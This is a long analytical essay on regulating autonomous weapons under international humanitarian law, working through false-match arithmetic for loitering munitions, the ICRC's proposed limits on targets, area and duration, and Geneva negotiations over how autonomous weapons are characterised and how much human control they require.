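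Civilian objects that soldiers use temporarily are even harder to classify. A profile of the bus described earlier would match it before, during and after the hour in which it carried troops. An object can also become a military objective through its purpose, meaning the enemy's intended use of it. The attacker then has to work out what the enemy is planning, which sensor readings seldom reveal.

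A person can become protected from attack within seconds, and a gesture may be enough. IHL prohibits attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or whom wounds or sickness have made defenceless, but there is no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France take a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as an offer to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder one. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain or move towards the enemy to get medical care.

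A civilian's protection from attack may depend on motive, because motive can settle whether an act counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. IHL still protects the thief from attack if the aim is to sell the weapons, but an attacker may strike during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy. Camera footage of the theft could be identical in both cases.

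### How many matches are false

A sensor can also be wrong, and the effect of its errors depends heavily on what else is in the area. Suppose the 400 square kilometres contain 12 radar vehicles and 600 other vehicles, and the munitions' software recognises 95% of the radar vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On average, it will produce 12 × 0.95 = 11.4 correct matches and 600 × 0.02 = 12 false ones, so about half of all matches are wrong. If the munitions are equally likely to come across any of the matches, about six of the twelve munitions will hit something other than a radar vehicle.

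The table changes one figure at a time.

| Situation | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 radars, 600 other vehicles | 11.4 | 12 | 51% |
| The same, but only 60 other vehicles | 11.4 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 600 others, but the software finds every radar | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| 600 others, but the software wrongly flags only 0.2% | 11.4 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 600 others, but six of the radars have left | 5.7 | 12 | 68% |

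Finding every radar hardly helps, because the false matches come from the other vehicles. Moving the search to a place with a tenth of the traffic helps as much as making the software ten times better at rejecting lorries, and a commander can do it within hours. The last row shows that the munitions become less trustworthy as the real targets leave or are hit, even though the software hasn't changed.

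A manufacturer who advertised "95% detection, 2% false alarms" would be telling the truth in all but two rows of the table, so a buyer would also need to know how many other vehicles to expect and what the 2% refers to. If it is the chance of an error each time a munition flies over a vehicle, and each pass is independent, ten passes would raise the chance of at least one error to about 18% per vehicle, or about 110 of the 600 vehicles.

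Real errors are less random than this. If the software confuses one model of lorry with a radar vehicle, it will probably do so on every pass. A district with a depot full of those lorries would suffer much more than the average district. Enemies can also cause errors deliberately, for instance by fitting dummy antennas to old vans. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, partly because of such deception.

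In the ICRC's view, activating such a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. The release among 600 other vehicles plainly fails this test if those vehicles are civilian. Even with 60, the chance of at least one false match is about 70%. With this software, the chance falls below 5% only if the area contains no more than two other vehicles. The ICRC also proposes allowing autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. For a sensor like this one, keeping the chance of a false match below 5% would require nearly that.

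### The proposed ban on targeting people

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It has called for new binding rules since 2021, when it warned of risks to combatants as well as civilians. Its August 2026 working paper proposes wording that would cover any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and any weapon whose target profile represents a person. The quoted words come from the law on anti-personnel mines.

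This ban covers only what triggers a weapon, so autonomous weapons could still kill people in many ways. For example, it would allow a munition to destroy a radar vehicle with its crew inside. That crew might be trying to surrender, so the ban wouldn't fully solve the problem of surrender. But the crew could at least climb out and walk away from the vehicle, whereas a person can't stop matching a target profile that describes people.

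The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that swarms unable to detect surrender or injury might leave no survivors. That could breach the separate prohibition on denying quarter, which means fighting with the intention of sparing nobody. Another worry is that police forces would acquire the weapons. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and sensor readings are unlikely to show whether those conditions are met.

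Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by Maya Brehm, draws on experience with "signature strikes", drone attacks in which people choose to strike groups of unidentified men because they show characteristics associated with terrorism. Brehm argues that such characteristics correspond poorly to legal categories such as membership of an armed group. Detecting a firearm, even together with data on clothing, gestures, height and location, would not be enough to make its carrier a lawful target. Targeting profiles can also be unfair, since one built around "men of military age" gives civilian men less protection than other civilians.

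An army might respond by fencing off a zone, removing everyone from it and letting the weapon fire at anyone who enters. Brehm objects that this reverses the burden of proof. IHL requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but people who stray into the zone would in effect have to show that they are not targets. Even in a closed border strip, which is probably the strongest case for an autonomous weapon that targets people, the person crossing might be a defector with raised hands or a child who has found a hole in the fence.

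The ban has some precedent in earlier treaties, which have often protected people more strictly than objects. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 but not anti-vehicle mines, and they prohibited lasers designed to blind people but not lasers for use against equipment. The ICRC thinks bans work best before armies deploy a weapon, as with blinding lasers. That may be partly because states give up a weapon more readily when they don't yet depend on it, so the record is weaker evidence of how well a ban would work once armies rely on autonomous weapons.

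Some supporters of a ban on targeting people would add no further prohibitions. A German army position paper of October 2019 suggested that prohibiting certain lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough to prevent undesirable weapons. Article 36 disagreed, because that approach left out multi-purpose weapons, "less-lethal" weapons and all weapons aimed mainly at objects.

### Objects that are military by nature

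The ICRC proposes limiting autonomous weapons that target objects to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and military radars. This would exclude a hotel where troops are sleeping, a bridge they are about to cross and a requisitioned bus, even when a soldier could lawfully attack them with another weapon.

The main reason is that a tank is likely to be a military objective both when the commander releases the weapon and when the weapon strikes, whereas the hotel may have guests again by then. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not making a military contribution. A commander cannot easily overcome that presumption without knowing which object the weapon will strike or when.

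Military objects are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones, which lowers the false-match rate. The ICRC contrasts a submarine's sonar signature, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with a profile of the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Fleeing civilians may well be driving similar trucks. Armed forces already use most autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, so the limit would mostly preserve existing practice.

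This rule would constrain some armies more than others. An armed group could use these weapons against an army's tanks, but the army largely could not use them against the group's pickup trucks. The army could reasonably call this unfair. It could still attack the trucks with weapons whose users choose each truck individually, though, and target profiles work worst for targets like pickups.

The limit restricts only what a weapon is intended to attack. The munitions in the example comply with it, even though half of their matches are wrong. The limit also does not protect people near a genuine radar. The ICRC therefore proposes it together with limits on the area, duration and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present.

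### Whether machines would distinguish better than soldiers

The best-known argument against a ban is that soldiers are often poor at telling civilians from fighters. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could do better because they feel no fear or anger and don't have to protect themselves. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to slow down because waiting could be fatal. A robot could wait and risk being blown up. Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", software that would block any proposed strike that broke rules derived from the law of war.

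Finland made a narrower claim of this kind on 1 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the Group that every weapon has a point after which a person can no longer abort the attack, but an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence can abort it at any time during the authorised operation. A munition that could swerve away on detecting a second vehicle beside the radar would be safer than one that could not.

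Article 36 calls such proposals "imaginary techno-fixes" that treat interpreting the law as computation. Human Rights Watch illustrated the difficulty in *Losing Humanity* (2012) with a frightened mother who runs after her children while they play with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may recognise that she is afraid and the children are playing, while a machine might register one person running towards it and two armed individuals. At the Group, Sri Lanka said that recognising surrender and assessing proportionality require reasoning that machines cannot perform.

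These replies show that the task is hard, but they don't prove that machines will always be worse at it than exhausted nineteen-year-old soldiers. If tests in realistic conditions showed that a machine made fewer fatal mistakes, the objection that law isn't computation would matter little to the people soldiers shot by mistake. So far there is little evidence of such a machine. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

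Machines with a lower error rate than soldiers could still make more mistakes, because they can examine far more possible targets. Suppose a soldier wrongly flags 5% of harmless vehicles but sees only 30 of them in four hours, making 1.5 mistakes on average. The munitions wrongly flag only 2%, but they examine 600 harmless vehicles and make 12 mistakes. Any comparison should therefore count mistakes per operation as well as per vehicle.

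Finland's example also doesn't depend on letting machines choose human targets. Software that can only call off a strike could save a family beside a target that a person selected, and the ICRC's ban would permit such software.

### Dignity and its critics

Some opponents would object even to a machine that never hit the wrong person. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot comprehend the value of a human life or the significance of its loss, so letting it determine who dies violates human dignity. Article 36 quotes a description of the victims as "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". It also argues that IHL leaves room for discretion, so a soldier may decide not to shoot a lawful target, perhaps because the man is washing or carrying a wounded friend. A commander who releases a weapon with a human target profile gives up that choice for everyone who fits the profile.

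Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, replied in *The Ethics and Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016) that this argument romanticises war, since armies have killed impersonally and on an industrial scale for more than a century. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each man in it, and it is hard to see why being killed by the shell is more dignified than being killed by an autonomous weapon. Wood's claim that autonomous weapons make no decisions also supports his reply.

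In its legal position paper, the ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, but in its June 2026 paper for governments, it warns of "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". Both can be true, because a commander may decide that anyone who fits a target profile will die, yet never decide about any particular person.

The comparison with artillery considerably weakens the dignity argument but doesn't refute it, because gunners at least judge that enemy soldiers are in the trench now and can hold their fire if they see a white flag. The argument is also hard to limit to weapons that target people, since the crew of the radar vehicle die without anyone considering them either. Article 36 accepts that many of its objections extend to weapons that target objects, and says only that such weapons may be justifiable in limited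 circumstances that nobody has yet defined. The problem of surrender is a stronger basis for a treaty, because states already agree that killing a surrendering soldier is unlawful.

### Whether existing law is enough, and the limit that disappeared

Several governments see no need for special rules on targets. On 1 September 2026 Israel told the Group that current IHL is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities, according to the United Nations transcript. Australia said it could not support wording that required the listed control measures in all circumstances. The United States described adjusting the types of targets as one way to direct a weapon's effects against military objectives. That would make such adjustments an option for commanders rather than a fixed limit.

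The ICRC agrees that IHL already imposes strict constraints, but points out that states disagree about what those constraints are and that a treaty would settle some of these disagreements. According to Varella, Pakistan argued in March that safeguards should be judged by whether they meet present-day challenges, regardless of whether their wording already appears in IHL. The history of mines supports this view, since IHL already prohibited indiscriminate attacks when most states concluded that anti-personnel mines needed their own ban.

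If the ICRC is right that lawful uses of autonomous weapons against people are barely imaginable, a ban on such uses would deprive a law-abiding army of almost nothing. Governments that reject a ban and rely on existing law should therefore be able to describe the use they want to keep. They could reply that a ban would be hard to undo if the technology improved. That is a fair concern about future weapons, but it doesn't address whether present law is adequate.

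The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS did not include the ban on targeting people, and some participants in the January consultation asked for it, according to Reaching Critical Will. The text did include a weak form of the limit on objects, under which states "should" restrict the use of autonomous weapons to "military objects". The usual legal term is "military objectives", so the meaning was uncertain. The ICRC reads the phrase as a limit to military objectives by nature. It could also have covered any object that is a lawful target at the time, including the bus while it carries troops. Read literally, it would have excluded people as targets, since a soldier is not an object.

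By July 2026 the draft no longer contained the limit. The ICRC objected that removing it significantly undermined the draft, but didn't explain why it had been removed. The clause may have been easy to cut because its wording was uncertain. States that took it to mean any lawful target could call it redundant, and those that took it to mean military objectives by nature could say it went beyond existing law. This is an inference, but it fits with Belgium's warning to delegations in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

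The ICRC asked the Group on 1 September to restore the limit, this time with the words "by nature". The chair listed his main changes two days later, on the eve of the report's adoption, and according to the United Nations transcript, restoring the limit was not among them. The draft that delegations debated on 1 September still mentioned types of targets among the things users could limit, but it didn't specify which types, so a state could have satisfied it with a profile that described people.

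## When and where the attack happens

A target profile describes what a weapon may strike, and the weapon strikes when and where it detects something that fits the profile. Its users therefore rarely know the time or place of a strike in advance. They can set limits on both, which matters because everything they know about the area dates from before they released the weapon.

### Why time and place are usually bounded

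A commander who sets the time and place of a strike has to know where the target will be then. This is easy with a bridge, but a radar vehicle may drive away, hide under trees or transmit for only a few minutes at a time. Armed forces use searching munitions largely because the munitions can wait for such a target to appear.

Ordinary weapons also often strike at a moment nobody has set. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 31 August 2026, Singapore told the Group that nobody can say exactly when a missile or torpedo will reach a moving target, and India made the same point about cruise missiles. The difference is how much the strike time can vary. A torpedo that should reach a ship in six minutes might take seven if the ship turns away, whereas each of the twelve munitions may strike at any point in four hours.

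Fuel also limits where the attack can happen, but only very loosely. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for four hours can cover 400 kilometres, twenty times the width of its search area. Only its navigation and software keep it inside the boundary the commander drew.

### How a judgement ages

Ireland told the Group that afternoon that the longer a weapon operates, and the further it ranges, the less reliable its operator's original assessment of the target becomes. A hypothetical example illustrates how fast this can happen.

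Suppose the commander knows more than in the original example. Scouts have photographed twelve radar vehicles at noon, there are no civilians near any of them, and the commander releases the munitions at once. Assume also that:

- in any hour there is a 5% chance that the surroundings of a given vehicle change materially, for instance because a family stops beside it;
- a change at one site doesn't make a change at another more likely;
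- nothing changes back before the strike;
- all twelve strikes come at four o'clock.

The chance that one site stays the same for four hours is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, so the chance that it changes is about 18.5%. The chance that all twelve sites stay the same for four hours is 0.95⁴⁸, or about 8.5%, because there are 48 hours in total in which a site could change. There is therefore about a 91.5% chance that at least one of the twelve judgements is out of date when the munitions strike, and on average about two of them are.

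| Time from judgement to strike | One target has changed | At least one of twelve has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 0.9% | 10% |
| 1 hour | 5% | 46% |
| 4 hours | 18.5% | 91.5% |
| 2 days | 91.5% | almost 100% |

The results depend on when and where the strikes are assumed to happen. If they come at random times between noon and four o'clock, the average judgement is two hours old, and the chance that at least one is out of date falls to about 70%. In an empty desert, where the hourly chance of a change might be 0.5%, the chance that at least one is out of date is about 21% even if all the strikes come at four o'clock.

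The least realistic assumption is that the sites change independently, since a ceasefire or a reopened road could bring people to many of them at once. In the extreme case, where the sites always change together, there is an 18.5% chance that all twelve judgements are outdated, and otherwise none are. The average number of outdated judgements is the same as if the sites changed independently, but an afternoon when all twelve are outdated is much more likely.

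A strike based on an outdated judgement may still be lawful. People may have left the site instead of arriving, or the radar may be valuable enough to justify the new risk. But nobody has considered the new facts, and the commander in the original example, who has no photographs, has even less information to begin with.

### Limits on area and duration

With these figures, the commander would have to limit the mission to about ten minutes to keep the chance of any outdated judgement below 10%. That is too short for most searches, but the commander could choose a limit between ten minutes and the full four hours. If each of the twelve munitions can search 50 square kilometres an hour, together they can cover the whole area in 40 minutes. Ending the mission after that first pass would lower the chance from 91.5% to about 34%. The other three hours and twenty minutes carry most of the risk and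 serve only to catch vehicles that were hidden or silent the first time, though they may be worth the risk if the radars are likely to stay hidden.

The commander could also keep the four-hour period but renew the judgement during it. If the munitions go out in three waves of four, each lasting 80 minutes, and scouts photograph the remaining sites again before each wave, no strike relies on a judgement more than 80 minutes old. The chance that at least one strike hits a changed site is then about 56%.

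Somebody can keep watching all of a smaller area, although any one site in it can change just as quickly. One observation drone might continuously cover a hilltop, but not 400 square kilometres. An observer who sees a car arrive can report it before the munition dives.

The Geneva drafts leave the figures for area and duration to states. On 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, the ICRC pointed out that the wording required only that users "can" limit area and duration. A munition with an adjustable timer could meet that requirement even if its user always chose the longest setting. The ICRC therefore opposed weakening the measures any further, and Bangladesh feared that the wording would make essential safeguards optional. Canada preferred the flexibility because it thought the appropriate measures depended on the context.

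That morning Stop Killer Robots had regretted the loss of an earlier provision that would have confined the weapons to a defined perimeter, according to the United Nations transcript. A perimeter is a firmer safeguard than a limit on "geographical scope" because an investigator can check whether a strike fell inside it. But unless a rule limited its size, the perimeter could still enclose half a province.

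No single time limit would suit every weapon. A ship's close-in gun may be left on for weeks over open sea, where little changes that affects civilians, while ten minutes may be too long for a weapon beside a market. But states have agreed on numerical limits for narrower categories of weapon. The Convention's protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, requires certain anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. At most one in ten may fail to do so, and a back-up feature must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. Negotiators might agree on a time limit for loitering munitions over inhabited land, even if they could never agree on one for all autonomous weapons.

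### Deactivation and self-destruction

A person can deactivate a munition before its time limit if the facts change, but only if somebody notices the change, understands that it matters and gets a message to the munition before it dives. If observers notice 80% of the changes in time, and the recall gets through in 90% of those cases, they prevent 72% of the strikes on changed sites. The chance that at least one such strike goes ahead then falls from 91.5% to about 47%. If the enemy jams every link, the chance returns to 91.5%.

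A built-in timer works without a radio link, but it cannot respond to the family beside the radar, so the two are not interchangeable. The December 2025 text was lenient in letting states choose either one. For a munition that searches for hours, a better rule would require both a timer and a link where a link is feasible, and a much shorter time limit where it isn't.

The built-in mechanisms also differ. In the mines protocol, self-destruction destroys the munition, self-neutralisation makes it inoperable through a built-in device, and self-deactivation makes it inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. For a flying munition, it also matters where this happens. If it explodes over a block of flats, it may kill people even though it did so within its time limit, and if it only disarms itself, it will fall out of the sky. Engineers can reduce the danger by having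 it fly to an empty field first, but somebody should make that decision about place before the release.

Human deactivation is of little use when an attack happens within seconds. On 1 September Singapore gave the example of air defence against fast incoming threats, where a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully during operation. The organisation INHR, which runs expert dialogues among leading states in military artificial intelligence, was concerned instead about software whose behaviour changes over time. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 31 August, it argued that the ability to intervene is not enough, because the person must also understand the system well enough to direct it. It recommended ways to slow, pause or modify a system's activity as well as to stop it. For the munitions, a pause might mean circling without diving while someone checks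 a site. A commander may find this easier to order than abandoning the mission, because it would set the mission back far less.

### Control before the attack or during it

Because judgements can become outdated, their timing also matters to the older dispute about when people must exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations in 2025 whether complying with IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes control it indirectly beforehand. Germany, Australia and France thought control beforehand could be enough, while Human Rights Watch wanted control at the time of attack.

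In the final session, Canada said on 1 September that control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. Cameroon had argued the day before that designing and programming a system does not by itself establish meaningful human control when the system uses force. The ICRC wants strict limits, but it agreed with Switzerland, Ireland and France that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

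"At the time of attack" is an imprecise phrase. If an attack starts when the munitions are released, a commander who releases them at noon and makes every judgement then has judged at the time of attack, even if the last strike comes four hours later. Human Rights Watch's reasoning is about having current facts, so the interval between judgement and strike matters more than whether the judgement counts as made "at the time of attack". A naval crew can judge in advance that anything flying at its ship at three times the speed of sound is a missile, and that judgement will probably hold all night, but a judgement that a farmyard is empty may be out of date within hours. Control beforehand can therefore be enough where the relevant facts are stable, or where the users keep them stable, for instance by closing a road.

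Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, argues that attackers cannot fully discharge their duty to verify targets at the moment they activate an autonomous weapon. He compares two configurations modelled on real systems and identifies which parts of verification people perform and which machines perform. If he is right, the commander's judgement at noon fulfils only part of the duty, because the munition has not yet found the object it will strike. Governments that rely on control beforehand would need to explain how the machine's part of the verification fulfils a human duty.

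### The exclusion in paragraph 25(a)

In the week before the Group adopted its report, this question of timing became a question about which weapons count as autonomous. Paragraph 25 of the draft contained the working characterisation. The ICRC (2026) had urged governments beforehand not to weaken it or reduce its scope. Subparagraph (a) had two sentences that pulled in opposite directions:

- A weapon still fell under the characterisation if a person had merely designed or programmed it, or had otherwise determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics.
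- A weapon did not fall under it if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determined "the specific target or group of targets".

Norway considered the second sentence a marked step back from the previous version. Norway thought that weapons that search for a long time or over a wide area deserved attention even if an operator had chosen the target. Turkey wanted to keep the exclusion in full.

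France correctly reassured delegates that IHL still applies to weapons outside the characterisation. But the draft's additional limits on area and duration, and its provisions on deactivation, apply only to weapons within it.

### What makes a group of targets specific

The chair proposed adding "specific" before "group of targets". The ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", because otherwise a state might treat "tanks" as a group and exclude any weapon that searched for them. Switzerland gave the example of all the tanks in a populated area over an extended period. Pakistan said that, in practice, people often define groups by their characteristics, so if such a group counted as specific, the second sentence would undo the first.

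The chair kept his word order. He replied that if every member of a group had to be a specific target, the word "group" would add nothing, since the text could refer to a target or targets. Mexico, Austria and Switzerland were happy with that shorter wording. Russia accepted the chair's version but not the ICRC's.

On 1 September Norway tried to show where the line lay, using three examples:

| What the operator has determined | Norway's reading |
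|---|---|
| one enemy vehicle, identified by its number plate | the weapon is excluded |
| a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road | the weapon is excluded, although nobody has singled out each tank |
| enemy fighters A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield | the weapon still counts as autonomous |

The convoy is a specific group because its members are together in space and time, while the three fighters have in common only that they are enemy combatants. Oddly, on this reading, the weapon that pursues A, B and C still falls under the characterisation, even though choosing them individually requires more human judgement than choosing a convoy. Norway's distinction makes better sense as a rule about surroundings. One person can look at a convoy and the road around it, but the surroundings of three scattered fighters change separately, like those of the twelve radar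 sites.

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded an understanding on 4 September that distinguishes a formation that personnel have picked out from a mere category. This gave Pakistan most of what it had asked for. It does not settle this case, because a state could say that its officers had determined the grouping of A, B and C, or of twelve photographed vehicles up to fifteen kilometres apart.

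Another difficulty is that the weapon may be unable to distinguish the chosen group from others of the same kind. Suppose the commander sends the munitions after a particular radar battery, a unit of several vehicles that scouts have seen. If the munitions recognise only the model of vehicle, and the battery has left, they may strike a different battery that has since arrived. Formally, a person determined the specific group, but the munitions were searching for a category. The exclusion should therefore apply only if the weapon can limit its attack to the group that the person chose. The chair's record supports that reading without stating it.

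### Moment, timing or circumstances

Even a correctly chosen target may be in different surroundings by the time the weapon finds it. On the morning of 31 August, Brazil proposed that personnel should also have to determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement" before the exclusion applied. It understood the second sentence as a way to leave out fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves to a chosen target after launch. These operate for a relatively short time, so their operators have a good idea of the circumstances. A loitering munition might search for the same target for hours or days, and Brazil thought this raised practically the same problems as autonomy.

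The invented figures support the distinction. The chance that the surroundings change before the strike is 0.3% for a missile that takes three minutes to arrive and 91.5% for a munition that strikes after two days, even though the same person may have chosen the same vehicle as the target of both.

That afternoon the chair proposed a shorter addition, "and the moment of engagement", which he said was meant for systems that lie dormant long after people have set their targets. Governments disagreed about what it would do, though Turkey and Pakistan both thought it would exclude fewer weapons from the characterisation, since personnel would have to determine both the target and the moment. Pakistan called the addition the most important improvement in the text, but Turkey opposed it because loitering munitions and fire-and-forget systems might no longer be excluded.

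On 1 September, Belgium worried that the addition, or any of the alternatives to it, would exclude an autonomous weapon once a person had set its target and the timing or circumstances in advance. Nigeria had a similar concern. But requiring the timing or circumstances to be set as well as the target narrows the exclusion. Without that second condition, setting the target would be enough to exclude the weapon, so Belgium's objection is really to the exclusion itself.

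The United Kingdom objected that nobody determines exactly when a mine, a loitering munition or a precision-guided munition meets its target. It suggested the phrase "circumstances of engagement", which it thought would cover the relevant considerations without including munitions already in use. Brazil agreed that circumstances mattered more than the exact time. France, Germany, Canada, South Africa and Norway also supported or accepted the British wording. Norway argued that choosing a specific target should not be enough to exclude a weapon.

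The United States found both "moment" and "circumstances" hard to understand. It proposed "the timing of the attack", because the sentence already referred to an attack and, in its view, an attack has time limits of its own. Personnel would have to think about the timing, even if they could not name the exact moment. Japan preferred this version.

Israel wanted to delete the addition. It argued that the critical judgement was complete once a person had determined the target. This argument is good for distinction, since a tank that was a military objective at noon will usually still be one at four o'clock. It is weaker for proportionality, which depends on who is near the tank. Israel was still willing to consider the British and American alternatives if a qualifier were added to keep "circumstances" from becoming too broad.

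China noted that passively triggered weapons have existed since the First World War, and said that requiring a person to determine the moment would bring many non-autonomous weapons under the characterisation. It proposed that the moment "may also be taken into account", depending on the operational context. Mines are a poor example for both China and the United Kingdom, because the people who lay a mine usually haven't chosen a specific ship or vehicle, so the exclusion wouldn't apply with or without the new words. A weapon that doesn't meet the exclusion is also not autonomous unless it can identify, select and engage targets by itself.

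Singapore opposed requiring people to "determine" the circumstances of an attack, because they can set limits on a mission but cannot determine the weather or what an adversary will do. It suggested that personnel should determine the target and "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack". South Korea supported this, but Brazil objected that a weapon could then escape regulation because somebody had chosen its target, even if the actual circumstances were unpredictable. Brazil was right about the effect, because anyone who plans a lawful attack already has to consider the expected circumstances, so Singapore's condition would add almost nothing.

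India, Singapore and Japan also pointed out that another part of the draft already dealt with duration and area. India thought the characterisation was too early a place to raise them. This reply fails for the weapons in dispute, because if a person's choice of target takes a munition outside the characterisation, the later paragraphs that would limit its flight to four hours, or any other period, don't apply to it.

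### What each wording would leave out

The original release of the twelve munitions counts as autonomous under every wording, because the commander has set only a target profile. Once the commander chooses a specific group, the classification depends on the wording. Suppose the group is one radar battery whose vehicles stay together, and the munitions can recognise only that battery. In one case, the battery is parked under observation and the munitions strike within ten minutes. In the other, it has driven off and the munitions search 400 square kilometres for up to four hours.

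| What personnel must determine, besides the target | Parked battery, ten minutes | Moving battery, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| nothing more | excluded | excluded |
| "the moment of engagement", read as an exact time | not excluded | not excluded |
| "the timing of the attack" | excluded | probably excluded |
| "the circumstances of engagement" | probably excluded | not excluded |
| nothing more, but they "take into account the anticipated circumstances" | excluded | excluded if the commander considered them |
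| nothing more, but the moment "may also be taken into account" | excluded | probably excluded |

"Moment" is too strict if it means an exact time, since even the ten-minute attack would fail the test, but too loose if it means any period that a person has set. Bangladesh noticed that a broad time window might satisfy the condition while the machine decided when to strike within it. The American wording has the same weakness, and uncertainty over what counts as one attack makes it worse. If the whole release is one attack, its timing is noon to four o'clock, which the commander has determined.

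"Circumstances" is the only wording in the table that separates the two cases as Brazil intended. The word is vague, and Singapore's point about the verb is fair. Drafters could have avoided most of the problem by asking whether the facts personnel used to judge the attack are still likely to be true when the weapon strikes. A short missile flight would usually pass that test, and a two-day search through a town would not. States would still argue about "likely", but at least the argument would be about the condition of the target's surroundings.

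### The wording the Group adopted

At the end of the debate on 1 September, the chair was still weighing versions of the British and American proposals. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegations the next morning that the previous evening's informal talks had made only some progress on the characterisation. On 4 September he put the agreed understandings of paragraph 25 on record. The second sentence remained, with the phrase "specific group of targets", but he mentioned no condition about the moment, timing or circumstances.

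His silence does not prove that the Group dropped the condition, because he was explaining disputed expressions and did not read out the whole paragraph. The adopted text was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement on 6 September. The chair's presentation to the Convention's members the following week did not discuss the sentence either. In the same United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had secured last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental, so the debate of 31 August and 1 September is an unreliable guide to the final wording. It is therefore unclear which of the additions, if any, the Group adopted.

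If it adopted none, a commander can pick out one radar battery and send munitions to search for it for two days without those munitions counting as autonomous weapons under the Group's text. The characterisation is a working one, and subparagraph (c) allows later changes, including adding or excluding particular types of weapon. The states that supported Brazil can therefore raise the matter again during the Group's next two years. But Norway warned on the first day of the session that narrowing a broad characterisation later is easier than widening a narrow one.

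## How a rule can set different degrees of control

A rule that defines which weapons are autonomous must also specify how much control people must keep over them. Drafters can require one level of control for every weapon, vary the level with the circumstances, regulate the weapon's effects and let its users choose the method, or add up a score. The table states each option as a rule and applies it to two releases of the twelve loitering munitions, one over 400 square kilometres and one over the fenced hilltop with its single radar vehicle.

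| Design | Rule | Release over 400 square kilometres | Release over the hilltop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | A person must choose every target, with time to deliberate. | prohibited | allowed only if someone keeps watching and can call off the strike |
| Graded | A person must choose every target, unless states have agreed an exception for this kind of use. | prohibited | perhaps allowed |
| Effects | Users must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects and limit them as the law requires. | prohibited if other vehicles are likely to trigger strikes | allowed while the hilltop stays clear |
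| Score | The weapon's total for control must reach a threshold that rises with the risk to civilians. | fails | passes |

### One level for every weapon

Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, discusses five levels of control in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. The table below lists them in the slightly modified form that Amoroso and Tamburrini use in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, and adds a description of how the munitions would work at each level.

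| Level | What the person does | The munitions at this level | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | selects the target and starts the attack | an officer finds a radar vehicle and sends a munition to it | ideal |
| 2 | chooses among targets that software suggests | the officer sees pictures of six matches and picks one | acceptable if the officer really deliberates |
| 3 | approves a target that software has selected | a munition proposes one vehicle and the officer answers yes or no | unacceptable |
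| 4 | supervises and can veto | a munition announces its target and dives unless the officer stops it | unacceptable |
| 5 | does nothing further after launch | the original release | unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3 because it encourages automation bias. He thinks level 4, where the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians.

Levels 2 and 3 differ only slightly. An engineer could turn a level 3 system into a level 2 system by making it show two poor alternatives beside the target it selected. Sharkey partly recognises this problem, warning that people may simply accept the top entry in a ranked list. He finds level 2 acceptable because of the time and attention the officer gives to the choice, so a rule that specified only the level would omit the most important condition.

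His conditions for meaningful control are also strict. The commander must know the situation in the target area when starting the attack, be able to notice and react to changes, think actively about the target, have enough time to do so, and have a quick way to stop the attack. Some ordinary weapons would not meet these conditions. A cruise missile may fly towards a building that nobody is watching, and a gunner can't call back a shell.

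The main objection to requiring a single high level of human control is that it would prohibit weapons few people object to. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the examples of Phalanx, Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming shells and missiles too fast for a person to choose each target. A defender of the uniform rule could reply that exceptions invite abuse, and that armed forces themselves have sometimes insisted that a person select the target. Britain's Brimstone missile originally searched for targets by itself. This mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that a person could guide by laser. This example supports the uniform rule for offensive weapons, but not for defensive ones used when a ship's crew has four seconds to stop a missile.

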